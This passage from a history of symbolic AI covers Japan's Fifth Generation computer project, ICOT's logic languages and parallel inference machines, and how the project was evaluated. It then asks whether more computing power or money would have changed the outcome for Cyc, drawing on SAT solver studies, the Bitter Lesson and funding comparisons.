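Japan's eleven-year Fifth Generation project had recently ended when Pratt questioned Cyc in 1994. It had put most of its effort into reasoning, as Pratt thought AI researchers should. Its engineers tried to make logical inference thousands of times faster and left most of the work of writing down knowledge to others.

### What the public expected

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented the plan at an international conference in October 1981. According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an online history, the project's research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, later recalled its early public image as sensational. Reports abroad described a ten-year effort to build machines that would translate languages, recognise patterns and reason almost like people. In a lecture printed as *Logic Programming* (1983), the logician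 J. A. Robinson told a Japanese audience that a Fifth Generation computer might let him speak to them in Japanese next time.

In a book about the project, Feigenbaum suggested using expert systems to increase fishing fleets' catches and manage energy. Creative Computing (1984) reported that Fuchi thought it unrealistic to expect such results within ten years.

The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel explained in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) that the first project report included a vision of knowledge engineering for political reasons, and that the public mistook this vision for the final targets. But the public was not entirely to blame. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, the British Prolog specialist David Warren called the original plan "rather broad and fuzzy", with some apparently grandiose objectives.

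The formal target was much narrower. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers. The planners wanted a prototype computer with about a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second, along with the software to run it. In 1987, Fuchi told a conference on machine translation that the project "does not directly include machine translation", though he hoped others would use its technology for that purpose.

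MITI planned for ten years and added an eleventh for evaluation and improvements. Furukawa gave these rounded budgets:

| Financial years | Purpose | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–84 | Basic technologies | ¥8 billion |
| 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | ¥22 billion |
| 1989–91 | A complete prototype | ¥21 billion |
| 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | ¥3.6 billion |

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total cost as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million at the time. That is about twice what Cyc had cost by 2022, and MITI spent it in less than a third of the time. Around 100 young engineers worked on the project, most on three-year loans from Japanese computer companies to ICOT, the institute that ran it.

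### How Prolog runs a logic program

ICOT started with Prolog, a logic programming language. Here is a complete Prolog program:

```
child(ann, beth).
child(ann, carl).
child(carl, dora).
grandchild(X, Z) :- child(X, Y), child(Y, Z).
```

The first three lines are facts. Ann has two children, Beth and Carl, and Carl has a child called Dora. The last line is a rule, in which ":-" means "if". Z is a grandchild of X if X has a child Y and Y has a child Z.

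Suppose someone asks for Ann's grandchildren by typing `grandchild(ann, Who)`. Prolog works backwards from the question, as MYCIN did:

1. It uses the rule to replace the question with two goals, to find a child Y of Ann and then to find a child of Y.
2. The first fact gives it Beth as a value for Y.
3. It looks for a child of Beth and finds none, so it goes back, discards Beth and tries Carl.
4. It finds that Carl has a child, and answers "Dora".
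5. If the user asks for more answers, it keeps going back and trying alternatives until none are left.

Prolog searches for answers automatically, so the programmer did not have to write the search procedure. This made it attractive for a project on knowledge processing, because people could state what they knew and the machine would derive what followed.

### Why a parallel computer needed another language

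The ability to go back causes trouble when many processors share the work. Suppose one processor looks for Ann's children while another looks for their children. The first finds Beth and passes her name on. If it later replaces Beth with Carl, the second has to undo its work on Beth, and any processor that used the second's results has to undo the work based on them.

An operating system can't undo some actions, such as sending a page to the printer, in order to try a different order of jobs. ICOT wanted to write the whole operating system in a logic language, so it needed one in which a program could commit to a choice.

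Keith Clark and Steve Gregory, of Imperial College London, had already designed such a language. The idea of committing to one choice came from Tony Hoare's work on communicating processes. The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro then developed a related language, Concurrent Prolog. In 1985, Kazunori Ueda at ICOT designed a simpler one, Guarded Horn Clauses, which became the basis of the project's main language, KL1. The history *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes the project as shifting away from Prolog when it combined logic programming with parallel computing.

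In a guarded clause, a vertical bar separates a test, called the guard, from the work to do if the test succeeds:

```
pick(ann, Y)  :- true | Y = beth.
pick(ann, Y)  :- true | Y = carl.
pick(carl, Y) :- true | Y = dora.
grandchild(X, Z) :- true | pick(X, Y), pick(Y, Z).
```

The guard "true" always succeeds. To find a grandchild of Ann, the machine can start both "pick" goals at once on different processors. The second goal waits until Y has a value. Two clauses match Ann, so the first goal commits to one and discards the other.

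If the program commits to Beth, that choice is final, so the second processor can use the name immediately without risk of having to undo its work. This makes it practical for hundreds of processors to cooperate. But Beth has no children, so the program fails to find a grandchild, even though Dora exists. Prolog would have gone back and tried Carl.

Commitment sometimes loses no answers. To find the larger of two numbers, a program can use one guard to test whether the first is at least as large as the second and another to test the reverse. When the numbers are equal, both guards succeed and either choice gives the right answer. A programmer can also recover Dora by asking for a list of all Ann's children and processing each one, in parallel if there are enough processors, but then has to write the search that Prolog did automatically.

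Warren thought this was a serious mistake. KL1 lacked Prolog's built-in search, and programmers had to specify the parallel work themselves, which is hard in complex knowledge-processing programs, the project's intended main use. Warren wanted the system to find opportunities for parallel work automatically. His own group had built Andorra-I, a language that combined Prolog's abilities with the essential features of KL1, so a compromise was possible by 1992.

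ICOT may have had no workable alternative to the kind of logic language it chose. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992), Clark argued that no other kind at the time could both run efficiently on many processors and express the communicating processes that an operating system needs. He was defending his own invention, but he agreed with Warren that a newer language would have been a better starting point in 1992.

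Carl Hewitt, a longstanding critic of logic programming, argued in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that ICOT had difficulty controlling concurrent work with clauses of this kind. For example, many users can safely read a shared record at once, but anyone changing it needs exclusive access. ICOT still wrote a complete operating system, PIMOS, in KL1, which Bibel put at about 133,000 lines.

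### The machines and their speed

ICOT first built the Personal Sequential Inference machine, or PSI, a workstation with a single processor that ran an extended form of Prolog. Some researchers used it to develop software while others worked on parallel hardware. ICOT then connected PSI processors to make an early parallel machine, the Multi-PSI, and finally built the Parallel Inference Machines, or PIMs.

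ICOT used five PIM designs to compare ways of connecting processors. According to *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*, the largest could have 512 processors, two could have 256 each, and two could have 16 each. None had the thousand processors in the original plan.

ICOT measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS). In each inference, the machine matches a goal to a fact or rule and replaces the goal with any conditions left to prove. Finding Ann's grandchild in Prolog takes four inferences, one for the rule and one each for the facts about Beth, Carl and Dora.

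| System | Inferences per second |
|---|---|
| Best Prolog systems when MITI announced the project | 40,000 at most |
| Target for the final prototype | 100 million to 1 billion |
| One processor of the two main PIMs | 300,000 to 600,000 |
| Full PIM with 512 processors | About 250 million |

The PIM speeds come from ICOT's demonstration guide *Parallel Inference System*. The last figure seems to be the speed of a single processor multiplied by 512, which would be accurate only if the processors never waited for each other. That is rarely true of real programs. But Bibel reported that the speed of some programs rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, and he and Warren both accepted that ICOT had passed 100 million.

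On these figures, the full PIM was about 6,000 times as fast as the best Prolog system of the early 1980s. Roughly a factor of 12 came from faster processors and a factor of 512 from using more of them. Warren called this speedup "quite remarkable", though he noted that a KL1 inference does a little less work than a Prolog one.

The benchmark was also easy. ICOT timed a program that joins two lists. Joining a list of 30 items to another takes 31 inferences, one for each item and one to finish. Only one rule applies at each step, so the program has nothing to search. A high LIPS figure shows that a machine can take steps quickly, but not that it can find the right ones among millions of assertions.

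### How ordinary workstations caught up

The PSI and PIM machines had special circuits for logic programs. Each piece of data carried a tag that gave its type, such as a number or a variable without a value, and the hardware could check the tag quickly.

By 1992, Prolog could run fast on general-purpose processors without special hardware. Newer chips used a small set of simple instructions that ran very fast, a design called RISC. Prolog compilers, which translate Prolog into machine instructions, had also improved. A good compiler could analyse a program in advance and leave out many checks that the special hardware had been built to speed up. Clark wrote that a $5,000 workstation now ran Prolog about as fast as a PSI, and it also ran all the ordinary software people depended on. The Lisp machine had lost its market in much the same way.

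Furukawa reported that the inference speed of a single ICOT processor had quadrupled every three years. If ordinary chips improved at the same rate, a special processor that was four times faster than them when its design was finished would lose its advantage in three years. Its designers had to keep producing new versions to stay ahead, and they had far fewer customers than the makers of ordinary chips.

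The parallel machines lasted a little longer. Warren thought commercial computers with many processors might come close to a PIM if someone moved ICOT's software onto them. Bibel, by contrast, expected special machines for logic to become crucial eventually, but conceded that progress in general-purpose chips might outweigh their advantage for the time being.

ICOT could have tested this more easily if it had not tied its software to its hardware. Running a large KL1 program required a PSI, a Multi-PSI or a PIM. In 1992 MITI decided to give the software away, and a two-year project followed to make it run on ordinary Unix computers. Almost all the evaluators had urged ICOT to do this. Evan Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, pointed out that Japanese companies had at least gained some experience designing processors, though they could presumably have gained it from a more conventional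 design.

### Who was supposed to supply the knowledge

In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987), Fuchi wrote that an advanced translation system would need a central knowledge base of dictionaries, grammar rules and common-sense rules. He listed three problems: how to express the knowledge, how to acquire large amounts of it, and how to process it. ICOT worked hard on processing knowledge and did a fair amount on expressing it, including a language called Quixote for representing knowledge and a system called DUALS that was meant to understand connected text.

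Researchers first conceived the Electronic Dictionary Research project as part of the Fifth Generation project, but MITI set it up separately, and Fuchi called it a "sister" project. Its ontology surprised Lenat by giving souls to large trees but not to small ones. When the project ended in 1994, its dictionary had about 400,000 concepts linked to words in Japanese and English. Such a dictionary can help a program choose between two meanings of a word, but it contains few general rules about how the world works. Fuchi had pointed to Cyc for common sense when Cyc was three years old.

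Fuchi also reported an experiment that shows why the division mattered. ICOT compared two programs for analysing the grammar of English sentences, running both on the same ordinary VAX computer. The older program, BUP, used Prolog and followed one possible analysis at a time, while the newer SAX used Guarded Horn Clauses and developed the possible analyses side by side.

| Sentence | Possible analyses | BUP | SAX |
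|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 112.5 seconds | 1.75 seconds |
| 2 | 1 | 23.5 seconds | 0.77 seconds |
| 3 | 6 | 61.5 seconds | 1.01 seconds |

SAX was 30 to 64 times faster without any parallel hardware, so a better method could save as much time as dozens of extra processors. But it produced five or six analyses for two of the three sentences, and grammar alone could not show which one the writer meant. The example of the Grand Canyon flying to New York poses the same problem. A computer a thousand times faster would have produced the same analyses sooner, but a program would still have needed common sense to choose between them.

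### The demonstration programs

ICOT wrote programs for several fields to show what the PIMs could do. One of them, HELIC-II, applied written laws and past cases to new legal cases. Others helped design computer chips or processed genetic data. *FGCS Assessment* points out that few such programs existed when the project began, so ICOT had to build its own.

Most of the project's applications remained demonstrations. In *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92*, the American researcher Ross Overbeek thought ICOT had put too little effort into building the best possible applications. He thought its work on combining biological databases could become the basis for a serious scientific advance, but it had not got that far. Shapiro (1992) blamed the "artificial setup" and thought the people who needed an application should have developed it where they would use it. ICOT's engineers had little time for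 applications anyway, because the hardware and operating system had taken most of the decade.

Theorem proving was the exception. A program called MGTP solved open mathematical problems, which only a handful of programs had ever done. In *Report on ICOT* (1992), Mark Stickel, who worked on theorem provers, wrote that a PIM with 256 processors had solved one of these problems in three hours. A single processor of the same power would have needed a month. Three hours on 256 processors is 32 days of computing, so the machine used almost all of its processing power.

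This is good evidence that faster inference can make a real difference. Few people would wait a month to test an idea, but they might test several a day if each took three hours. However, a mathematical problem comes with all the facts a prover needs, in a few exact statements. The everyday problems in the project's early publicity leave out most of the relevant facts, such as whether someone might be lying or whether the room is dark.

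### What the foreign evaluators concluded

On 3 June 1992, ICOT invited foreign researchers to a closed evaluation workshop in a Tokyo hotel. Fuchi himself chaired it, according to ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992). Many of the guests had worked with ICOT for years. Clark had helped invent the kind of language ICOT used, and Bibel admitted that readers might consider him biased because he had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979.

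Shapiro, who had also influenced the project, called the meeting "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials who attended. One logic-programming researcher after another praised the project and urged the ministry to keep ICOT open. As far as Shapiro knew, they had not coordinated their speeches, and he wondered whether their opinions might be sensible after all.

These friendly reviewers' comments are more useful as evidence where they go against the reviewers' own interests. Most of the reviewers thought the hardware would matter less in the long term than the software, and some called the investment in hardware a mistake. Shapiro concluded that ICOT had reached its technical goals, but that its applications proved only that the approach was practical, not better than the alternatives. Warren wanted ICOT to compare its programs with the best conventional ones,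 since a program that runs 200 times faster on 200 processors may still be slower than a well-written program on one. Bibel judged the project an "outstanding success" as science but put its economic impact so far at close to zero.

The reviewers also criticised how MITI had organised the work. Warren thought that nobody could plan ten years of basic research in advance, and that the fixed stages and the machines due at each had made it hard to change direction. ICOT could not choose most of its staff, who left after three years. Seif Haridi and Siwert Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, added that a fixed deadline and temporary staff had made it largely impossible to produce both the best science and the most useful products.

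The same rotation had the benefit of training a generation of computer scientists. Tick, who had worked at ICOT, considered this a subtler success that fewer observers had been able to judge. The researchers returned to their companies with advanced skills and international contacts, an unusual number earned doctorates, and several became professors.

The New York Times was much harsher. Two days after the workshop, it reported that the project was "fizzling to a close", having failed to meet many of its goals or to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Thayer Watkins reproduces the article in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Fuchi told the paper that critics had called the project too reckless ten years earlier and now complained that it had not achieved its grand goals.

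Both verdicts are reasonable because they judge the project against different goals. ICOT built a very fast parallel inference machine, with a speed at about the lower end of its target. It had never formally promised a machine that could translate, converse or reason like an expert across many fields, and it did not build one. But MITI had allowed people to expect such a machine, and some of the project's public support probably depended on that expectation.

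Ueda defended the project's technical work in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency: The hard-won lessons of the Fifth Generation Computer project* (2018). He described the goal as parallel inference technology and logic programming as the project's "central working hypothesis". He wrote that KL1 had to be general enough to express many kinds of parallel program and a whole operating system, so ICOT aimed to design a concurrent language and not just a faster Prolog. He also traced how these ideas developed after the project ended. He has said elsewhere that even 25 years was too soon to judge the project's concepts.

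He is right about the formal goal, and a language can influence later ones long after its machines are gone. But his defence also shows how far the project had moved from its original use for logic. As KL1 became more of a general language for parallel computing, it became less like an engine for drawing conclusions from what people know. Warren doubted that it was still logic programming in the original sense.

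### Whether fast inference was the missing ingredient

The parallel inference machines (PIMs) made it possible to solve a few problems in mathematics, but they did not make translation or conversation possible. If slow inference had been the main obstacle to intelligent machines, a machine thousands of times faster should have made some difficult everyday tasks like these possible. This counts against the idea that researchers in 1982 already had the right programs and only needed a faster computer.

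The combinatorial explosion is one reason the extra speed was of limited use, because even a machine with 256 processors can search only a few steps further in the same time. The theorem prover MGTP benefited because its problem needed only a month of searching, which the extra processors cut to an afternoon. A search that needed a million years would still have taken thousands of years with the same speedup.

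The experiment was incomplete because ICOT never gave its machines a large store of everyday knowledge. Someone who believed in the Knowledge Principle would have predicted the result in 1982, since the principle implies that a fast machine with little knowledge should achieve little. A proper test would have combined a PIM with something like Cyc, but Cyc was still far from finished in 1992. Cyc also depended on trying many lines of reasoning, so anyone who moved it to a PIM would first have had to write, in KL1, the search that ICOT had given up to make the machine fast.

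## Whether more computing power or money would have changed the outcome

ICOT's machines were fast but had little everyday knowledge. Cyc had far more, and its computers became faster every few years without any effort from Lenat's team. Cyc's history therefore gives some evidence of whether faster computers help a program with that much knowledge, which the Japanese project never tested.

### What a faster computer buys

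When b rules apply at each step, a program has to search about b^d paths to find a chain d steps long. A computer that is S times faster can search S times as many paths in the same time, which lengthens the chain by log S / log b steps:

| Choices per step | Extra steps from a thousandfold speed-up | Extra steps from a millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 3 |

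If a program has ten choices at each step of a chain of reasoning, a millionfold speed-up lets it search six steps further. A program that had managed chains of six steps could then manage twelve, which would noticeably widen the range of questions it could answer. But adding six more steps would require another millionfold speed-up.

Reducing the number of rules a program considers at each step can speed up a search as much as a faster computer can. In a 20-step search, considering five rules at each step instead of ten cuts the number of paths by a factor of about a million (2²⁰).

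### Forty years of faster machines

The computing power a dollar could buy doubled roughly every two years for much of Cyc's history. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 740,000 (2 to the power 19.5) from 1984 to 2023. This is a rough estimate, and after about 2005 much of the gain came from extra processors, which help only if a program can divide up its work. Still, Cyc had something close to the millionfold speed-up in the table.

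The extra speed must have helped with some questions, but Cycorp still switched off the general theorem prover in 2010, when the company's computers were, by the same estimate, about 8,000 times as powerful as in 1984. Cyc also did not begin to learn by reading.

Cyc's history doesn't isolate the effect of faster computers, because the knowledge base was growing too. Suppose Cyc could at first search six steps ahead, with ten choices at each step. If added rules raised the number of choices to 100 per step, a computer a million times faster would still search only six steps. Nobody has published figures for how the number of choices changed, so the gain from speed alone is unknown. But Lenat's plan always required the knowledge base to grow, and faster computers were not enough to make that plan work.

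Cycorp could also have bought more speed at any time. From 2006, Amazon rented computers for ten cents an hour, so a thousand of them for a day would have cost $2,400. In 2008 Cycorp joined the Large Knowledge Collider, a European project to reason over more than a billion simple statements by dividing the work among many machines. The project ended in 2011, and no published result shows that it gave Cyc any important new ability.

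Lenat didn't seem to think that Cyc was short of computing power. In the 2000s he liked to point out that Cyc, running on a single server, could work out whether the Space Needle or the Eiffel Tower was taller, while Google, with 15,000 servers, could only find their heights.

### How better algorithms shrink the search

A defender of Cyc can reply that its problem was poor search methods, and that researchers might have found better ones. The best measurements of progress in search methods come from satisfiability, or SAT, a simpler problem in logic. A SAT problem is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. A program called a solver has to find values that meet all the conditions or prove that none exist. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations of values, so this is another combinatorial explosion.

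Suppose a solver is planning a school timetable. It puts chemistry on Monday, makes 20 two-way choices about other classes, and only then checks whether the laboratory is free. The laboratory is full all day Monday. A simple solver changes its latest choice, perhaps whether French comes before history, and checks the laboratory again. It can run into the same problem about a million times before it tries chemistry on another day.

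A newer kind of solver works out which choices caused the conflict. Here it finds that the only cause was putting chemistry on Monday, so it adds the condition "chemistry is not on Monday" and jumps straight back to that choice. This method, called conflict-driven clause learning, became dominant in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

To separate the effect of such ideas from that of faster hardware, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new solvers on old and new computers. The old computer had a 1999 Pentium III processor and the new one dated from 2019. Three solvers from each period had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems:

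| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 37–73 solved (average 53) | 71–93 solved (average 80) |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 77–106 solved (average 94) | 188–195 solved (average 191) |

Two decades of better algorithms therefore helped slightly more than two decades of better hardware. However, the teams tied at 124 problems each when a problem counted as solved if any of a team's three solvers solved it. The two kinds of progress also reinforced each other. Better hardware alone raised the average by about half and better software alone by about three-quarters, but together they more than tripled it.

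The same researchers tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that represent different generations of solver. Knuth's simple backtracking program solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, while his clause-learning program went from 31 to 98. Twenty years of hardware improvements helped only the better of these two methods. Simplifying each problem first also helped, raising the backtracking program's total to 45 on the new computer.

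In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) ran solvers that won competitions from 1992 to 2022 on identical hardware and found large improvements. Most of the progress came in occasional jumps, including one in the mid-2000s, when solvers started to simplify problems before searching. The researchers had helped run the competitions or entered them, so they had an interest in showing progress. Developers had also tuned newer solvers on older problems. But the newer solvers also did better on problems from 2002, which their developers were unlikely to have tuned them for.

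A method with an exponential worst case can still work in practice. SAT solvers, for example, now routinely handle problems that a simple search could not solve on any computer. With similar progress, Cyc's engineers could have reduced the number of choices at each step. Learning from past searches did cut Cyc's reasoning time by about a factor of ten.

But SAT solvers have an easier job. Each problem comes with a complete list of variables and exact conditions, while Cyc's rules have exceptions and apply to anything that fits them. For example, one rule is that people are happy to learn that someone they love has achieved something important. Because this rule involves two people and an achievement, a program would have to write out a billion separate cases to turn it into SAT conditions for 1,000 people and 1,000 achievements. Researchers have ways to avoid writing out most of these cases,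 but it is much harder to know in advance which ones matter.

A better solver also couldn't have found an answer that didn't follow from the knowledge base. At best, it would have stopped searching for one sooner.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks Cyc's whole approach was a mistake. He argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computing power had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. If computing power stays fixed, researchers can improve a program mainly by building in what they know. This works at first, but progress levels off. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, and a method that can use the extra power overtakes their program.

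He gave four examples:

- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.
- In speech recognition, programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones in a competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s.
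- In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features that people had chosen.

Expert systems and Cyc fit this pattern fairly well. MYCIN and XCON succeeded quickly with hand-written knowledge. Cyc's progress towards learning stalled, and language models that learned from text overtook Cyc.

Sutton's argument works less well for search, which he named alongside learning as one of the two methods that can use almost unlimited computing power. ICOT's machines and Cyc's prover were both built for search, but much greater speed helped them only a little. Chess suits search much better because a program can score an unfinished game, for example by counting the pieces. Looking one move further ahead can therefore help even if the program never reaches the end of the game. A search for a logical proof usually produces nothing useful if it stops one step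 short of the answer.

Human knowledge also contributed to the success in chess, since the 1997 program used a scoring method that people had largely designed by hand. According to Scientific American, many researchers think Sutton overstated the case. It gives the example of Stockfish, the best chess program, which combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of possible moves.

Applying the lesson to 1984 also relies partly on hindsight. A researcher who accepted it then would have had neither the computers nor the text to train a useful language model, and would have waited more than 30 years for them. Lenat was right that learning from scratch would not work soon, but wrong to think it never could. This mistake mattered more later, when learning systems were improving quickly and Cycorp kept to nearly the same plan.

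### The hardware lottery

Perhaps symbolic AI lost because it suited the available hardware and software less well than its rivals did. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argued that a research idea can win for this reason rather than because it is better than the alternatives. People may then wrongly conclude that the losing ideas were bad.

Researchers had worked out most of the methods for neural networks decades before computers were fast enough to make them practical. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics processors, chips that companies had developed mainly for video games. These chips are fast because they do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, which is most of what a neural network needs. Logical search benefits much less because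 each path can require different rules and facts.

Hardware that favored neural networks could explain why symbolic AI fell behind after about 2012, but not why Cyc and the expert systems ran into trouble earlier. In the 1980s, the hardware favored symbolic AI. Ordinary computers suited Lisp and Prolog, and companies and governments also paid for special machines to run them. Neural networks had no comparable support then, but they later overtook symbolic AI.

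The SAT experiment offers a small example of Hooker's effect within symbolic AI. The solver that won the main competition in 2019 solved the most problems on the new computer, but on the old one it solved fewer than the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspected that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware. A chip designed for logical search might therefore have helped Cyc's engine.

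### Why computing power becomes knowledge only in a learning system

If Cyc had been given a computer a million times faster in 1994 and asked Vaughan Pratt's questions again, it would have derived more consequences from the assertions it had. But it still could not have connected hunger with starvation unless its assertions stated or implied that connection. The amount of knowledge in Cyc depended on how many hours people spent writing assertions, and a faster computer saved them only some of the waiting between tests.

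A language model, by contrast, uses computing power to learn from text. During training, it predicts the next word of a text, and a program measures how wrong the prediction was and slightly changes millions or billions of numbers in the network to make the right word more likely. Training on stories about failed harvests and famines makes the model more likely to predict words about death after words about hunger, and nobody has to write down the connection between the two. More computing power lets developers train a larger network or use more text, but it isn't enough alone because the text has to exist.

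Symbolic programs can also use computing time to produce knowledge if they can test new ideas quickly, as EURISKO did in simulated battles. Cyc had no comparable way to test common-sense claims, such as that people die without food, because it could not simulate the everyday world.

### AlexNot: symbolic search without a large knowledge base

A recent program shows how far such a search can get with modern computers. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles that are meant to be fairly easy for people but hard for AI. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the "before" grid into the "after" grid, then apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule, so a programmer can't write the rules in advance.

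AlexNot, which Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, presented in 2026, contains no neural network. It searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid:

1. It generates candidate programs from simple operations on grids.
2. It scores each candidate on how many mistakes it makes and how complicated it is.
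3. It keeps promising candidates and changes them to produce new ones, much as breeders select plants. Hand-written pattern detectors suggest which changes to try.
4. It keeps several good explanations, not only the best one, in case the examples fit more than one rule.

The complexity score stops the program from memorising the examples. Suppose every "after" grid is the mirror image of the one before. A program that lists the colour of each square would make no mistakes on the examples, but would be long and useless on a new grid. "Reflect the grid" is far shorter and works on both. In this sense, Case and Danger treat understanding as compression.

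AlexNot scored 13.33 percent on the public puzzles, the equivalent of 16 out of 120, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035. ARC Prize, which runs the contest, lists the top three scores from 2025 as 24.0, 16.5 and 12.6 percent, at $0.20 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times AlexNot's cost. The scores are less directly comparable than the costs because the 2025 entries faced private puzzles that their developers could not see. The contest also limits computing power, and the largest commercial language models score much higher.

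Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with the neural program that had won in 2025. The combination scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard, which suggests that AlexNot could solve some puzzles that the neural program could not. A second version used small amounts of noisy data to rediscover equations that describe real processes in physics, biology and business.

This is good evidence that symbolic search can find rules that nobody gave it. A computer ten thousand times slower would take about three and a half days to do 30 seconds of work, so such experiments would have been very slow in the 1980s. More computing power might therefore have helped the kind of research that Lenat left when he moved from EURISKO to Cyc.

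AlexNot is weak evidence for Cyc because it isn't knowledge engineering. Case and Danger gave the program a small set of basic concepts, such as movement and counting, to combine. They did not interview puzzle experts or write a rule for each puzzle. Unlike PUFF and Cyc, AlexNot meets the condition that builders should not have to add knowledge for each new task. But it does so on grid puzzles, where it can check a guess against exact examples within a fraction of a second, and few everyday questions come with such examples. Case and Danger also do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

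### What the large programmes spent

Cyc was cheap for such an ambitious project. Here is a rough comparison, using American consumer prices to adjust for inflation:

| Project | Years | Cost at the time | Approximate cost in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | 1984–2022 | $200 million | $300 million |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | ¥54 billion | $1 billion |
| Alvey Programme (Britain) | 1983–1988 | £350 million | $1.4 billion |
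| Strategic Computing Initiative (US) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Training GPT-4 | 2022 | Over $100 million | Over $110 million |

The figure for Cyc is the least certain because nobody has published its spending year by year. By one account it had cost $60 million by 2002, including $25 million from the American military, but that total is less than Cycorp's own figure for 1995. The Japanese total is Ishikawa's, and exchange rates make its conversion rough. Britain's total includes about £150 million from industry. The figure for GPT-4 comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and covers training but not the years of research before it. Later models cost more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about $1 billion.

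Cyc received about $8 million a year in today's money. Its defenders can fairly say that nobody ever funded the idea on a scale that matched its goal.

Three government programmes that funded symbolic AI cost about $5 billion in today's money, and none came close to general intelligence. But much of that money went to other work. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative also paid for computer chips, speech recognition, computer vision and a self-driving vehicle. Alvey covered chips and software engineering as well as knowledge-based systems. Neither programme tried to write down common sense on Cyc's scale, so their results are better evidence about expert systems and hardware than about Cyc's approach.

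### The price of 100 million assertions

In 2001 Lenat estimated that a typical person knows about 100 million things. The price of writing that many assertions depends almost entirely on the cost of each one:

| Cost per assertion | Basis | Cost of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0.70 | The low estimate for Cyc after 2015 | $70 million |
| $5 | The estimate for 1990–2010 | $500 million |
| $67 | 80 minutes of work at $100,000 per person-year | $6.7 billion |

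The lowest price is unrealistic for common sense, and the highest would apply only if every assertion were a general rule. If one in ten were a general rule and the rest cost $5 each, the total would be about $1.1 billion, roughly what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation project. A government that believed in Lenat's plan could therefore have paid for it.

Hiring enough people would have been harder. At 80 minutes each, 100 million assertions would have taken 5,000 people about 13 years. Cycorp never had more than about 200 employees, and its staff took some of the hardest questions to Lenat. If 5,000 people had each brought him one such question a week, he would have faced 1,000 every working day. A larger project would have needed written standards that let people settle these questions without him.

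The best argument that Cyc stopped too soon is that its ability to answer questions might have grown much faster than its store of assertions. Suppose a question requires five common-sense facts, and Cyc has each with a probability of 50 percent. If the gaps are independent, Cyc has all five only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). At 90 percent coverage, it has all five 59 percent of the time. A knowledge base could therefore look useless for years and then improve quickly as the last gaps closed.

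But this argument holds only if Cyc could have found the five facts once it had them. Tripling the number of assertions would have given its engine more rules to consider at each step, and the engine was already struggling. The new assertions would also have had to fill the right gaps, and nobody knows whether Cyc's coverage was closer to 50 percent or 5 percent.

A larger knowledge base alone would not have enabled Cyc to read English, so its knowledge would have stopped growing when the money ran out.

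Cycorp could have tested the value of more knowledge quite cheaply, but it never published such a test. It could have asked Cyc a few thousand varied questions, deleted two-thirds of the assertions at random, and asked the same questions again. If performance had collapsed, this would have suggested that adding assertions was still improving Cyc rapidly and that more were worth buying. If performance had barely changed, the extra $1 billion would probably have been wasted.

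### Clients, secrecy and OpenCyc

Cycorp spent only part of its money on common sense. Between 1996 and 2005, about half its revenue came from American government agencies and most of the rest from companies that wanted help with their databases. In 2005 Lenat said that "maybe 50 percent of the funding" moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go. If he was right, unconditional funding of the same size could have doubled the useful work.

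A doubling would have been valuable, but small compared with the gap between Cyc's 30 million assertions and the 100 million to 500 million that the team's early estimates implied. Client work gave the staff real problems and deadlines, and the company might not have survived to its second decade without it.

Secrecy probably did Cyc more damage than a lack of computing power or money. Outside researchers could not find errors in the full system, write better reasoning modules for it or measure its progress. Secrecy also made work harder for Cycorp's own staff. One former employee recalled spending whole days looking through versions of the same system, written up to 20 years apart, with no indication of which ones still worked. Outside users would have pressed the company to clean this up.

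In 2001 Cycorp began to release OpenCyc, a free version of Cyc that contained much of the upper ontology and some of the more specific categories. Lenat planned to make the rest public too, two or two and a half years behind the private version, but this never happened. Cycorp issued the last version of OpenCyc in 2012 and withdrew it in 2017, explaining that people had confused the fragment with Cyc itself. ResearchCyc, which offered researchers more of the knowledge base, closed in about 2019. By then Cycorp had also removed most of its tutorials and technical documentation from the public web.

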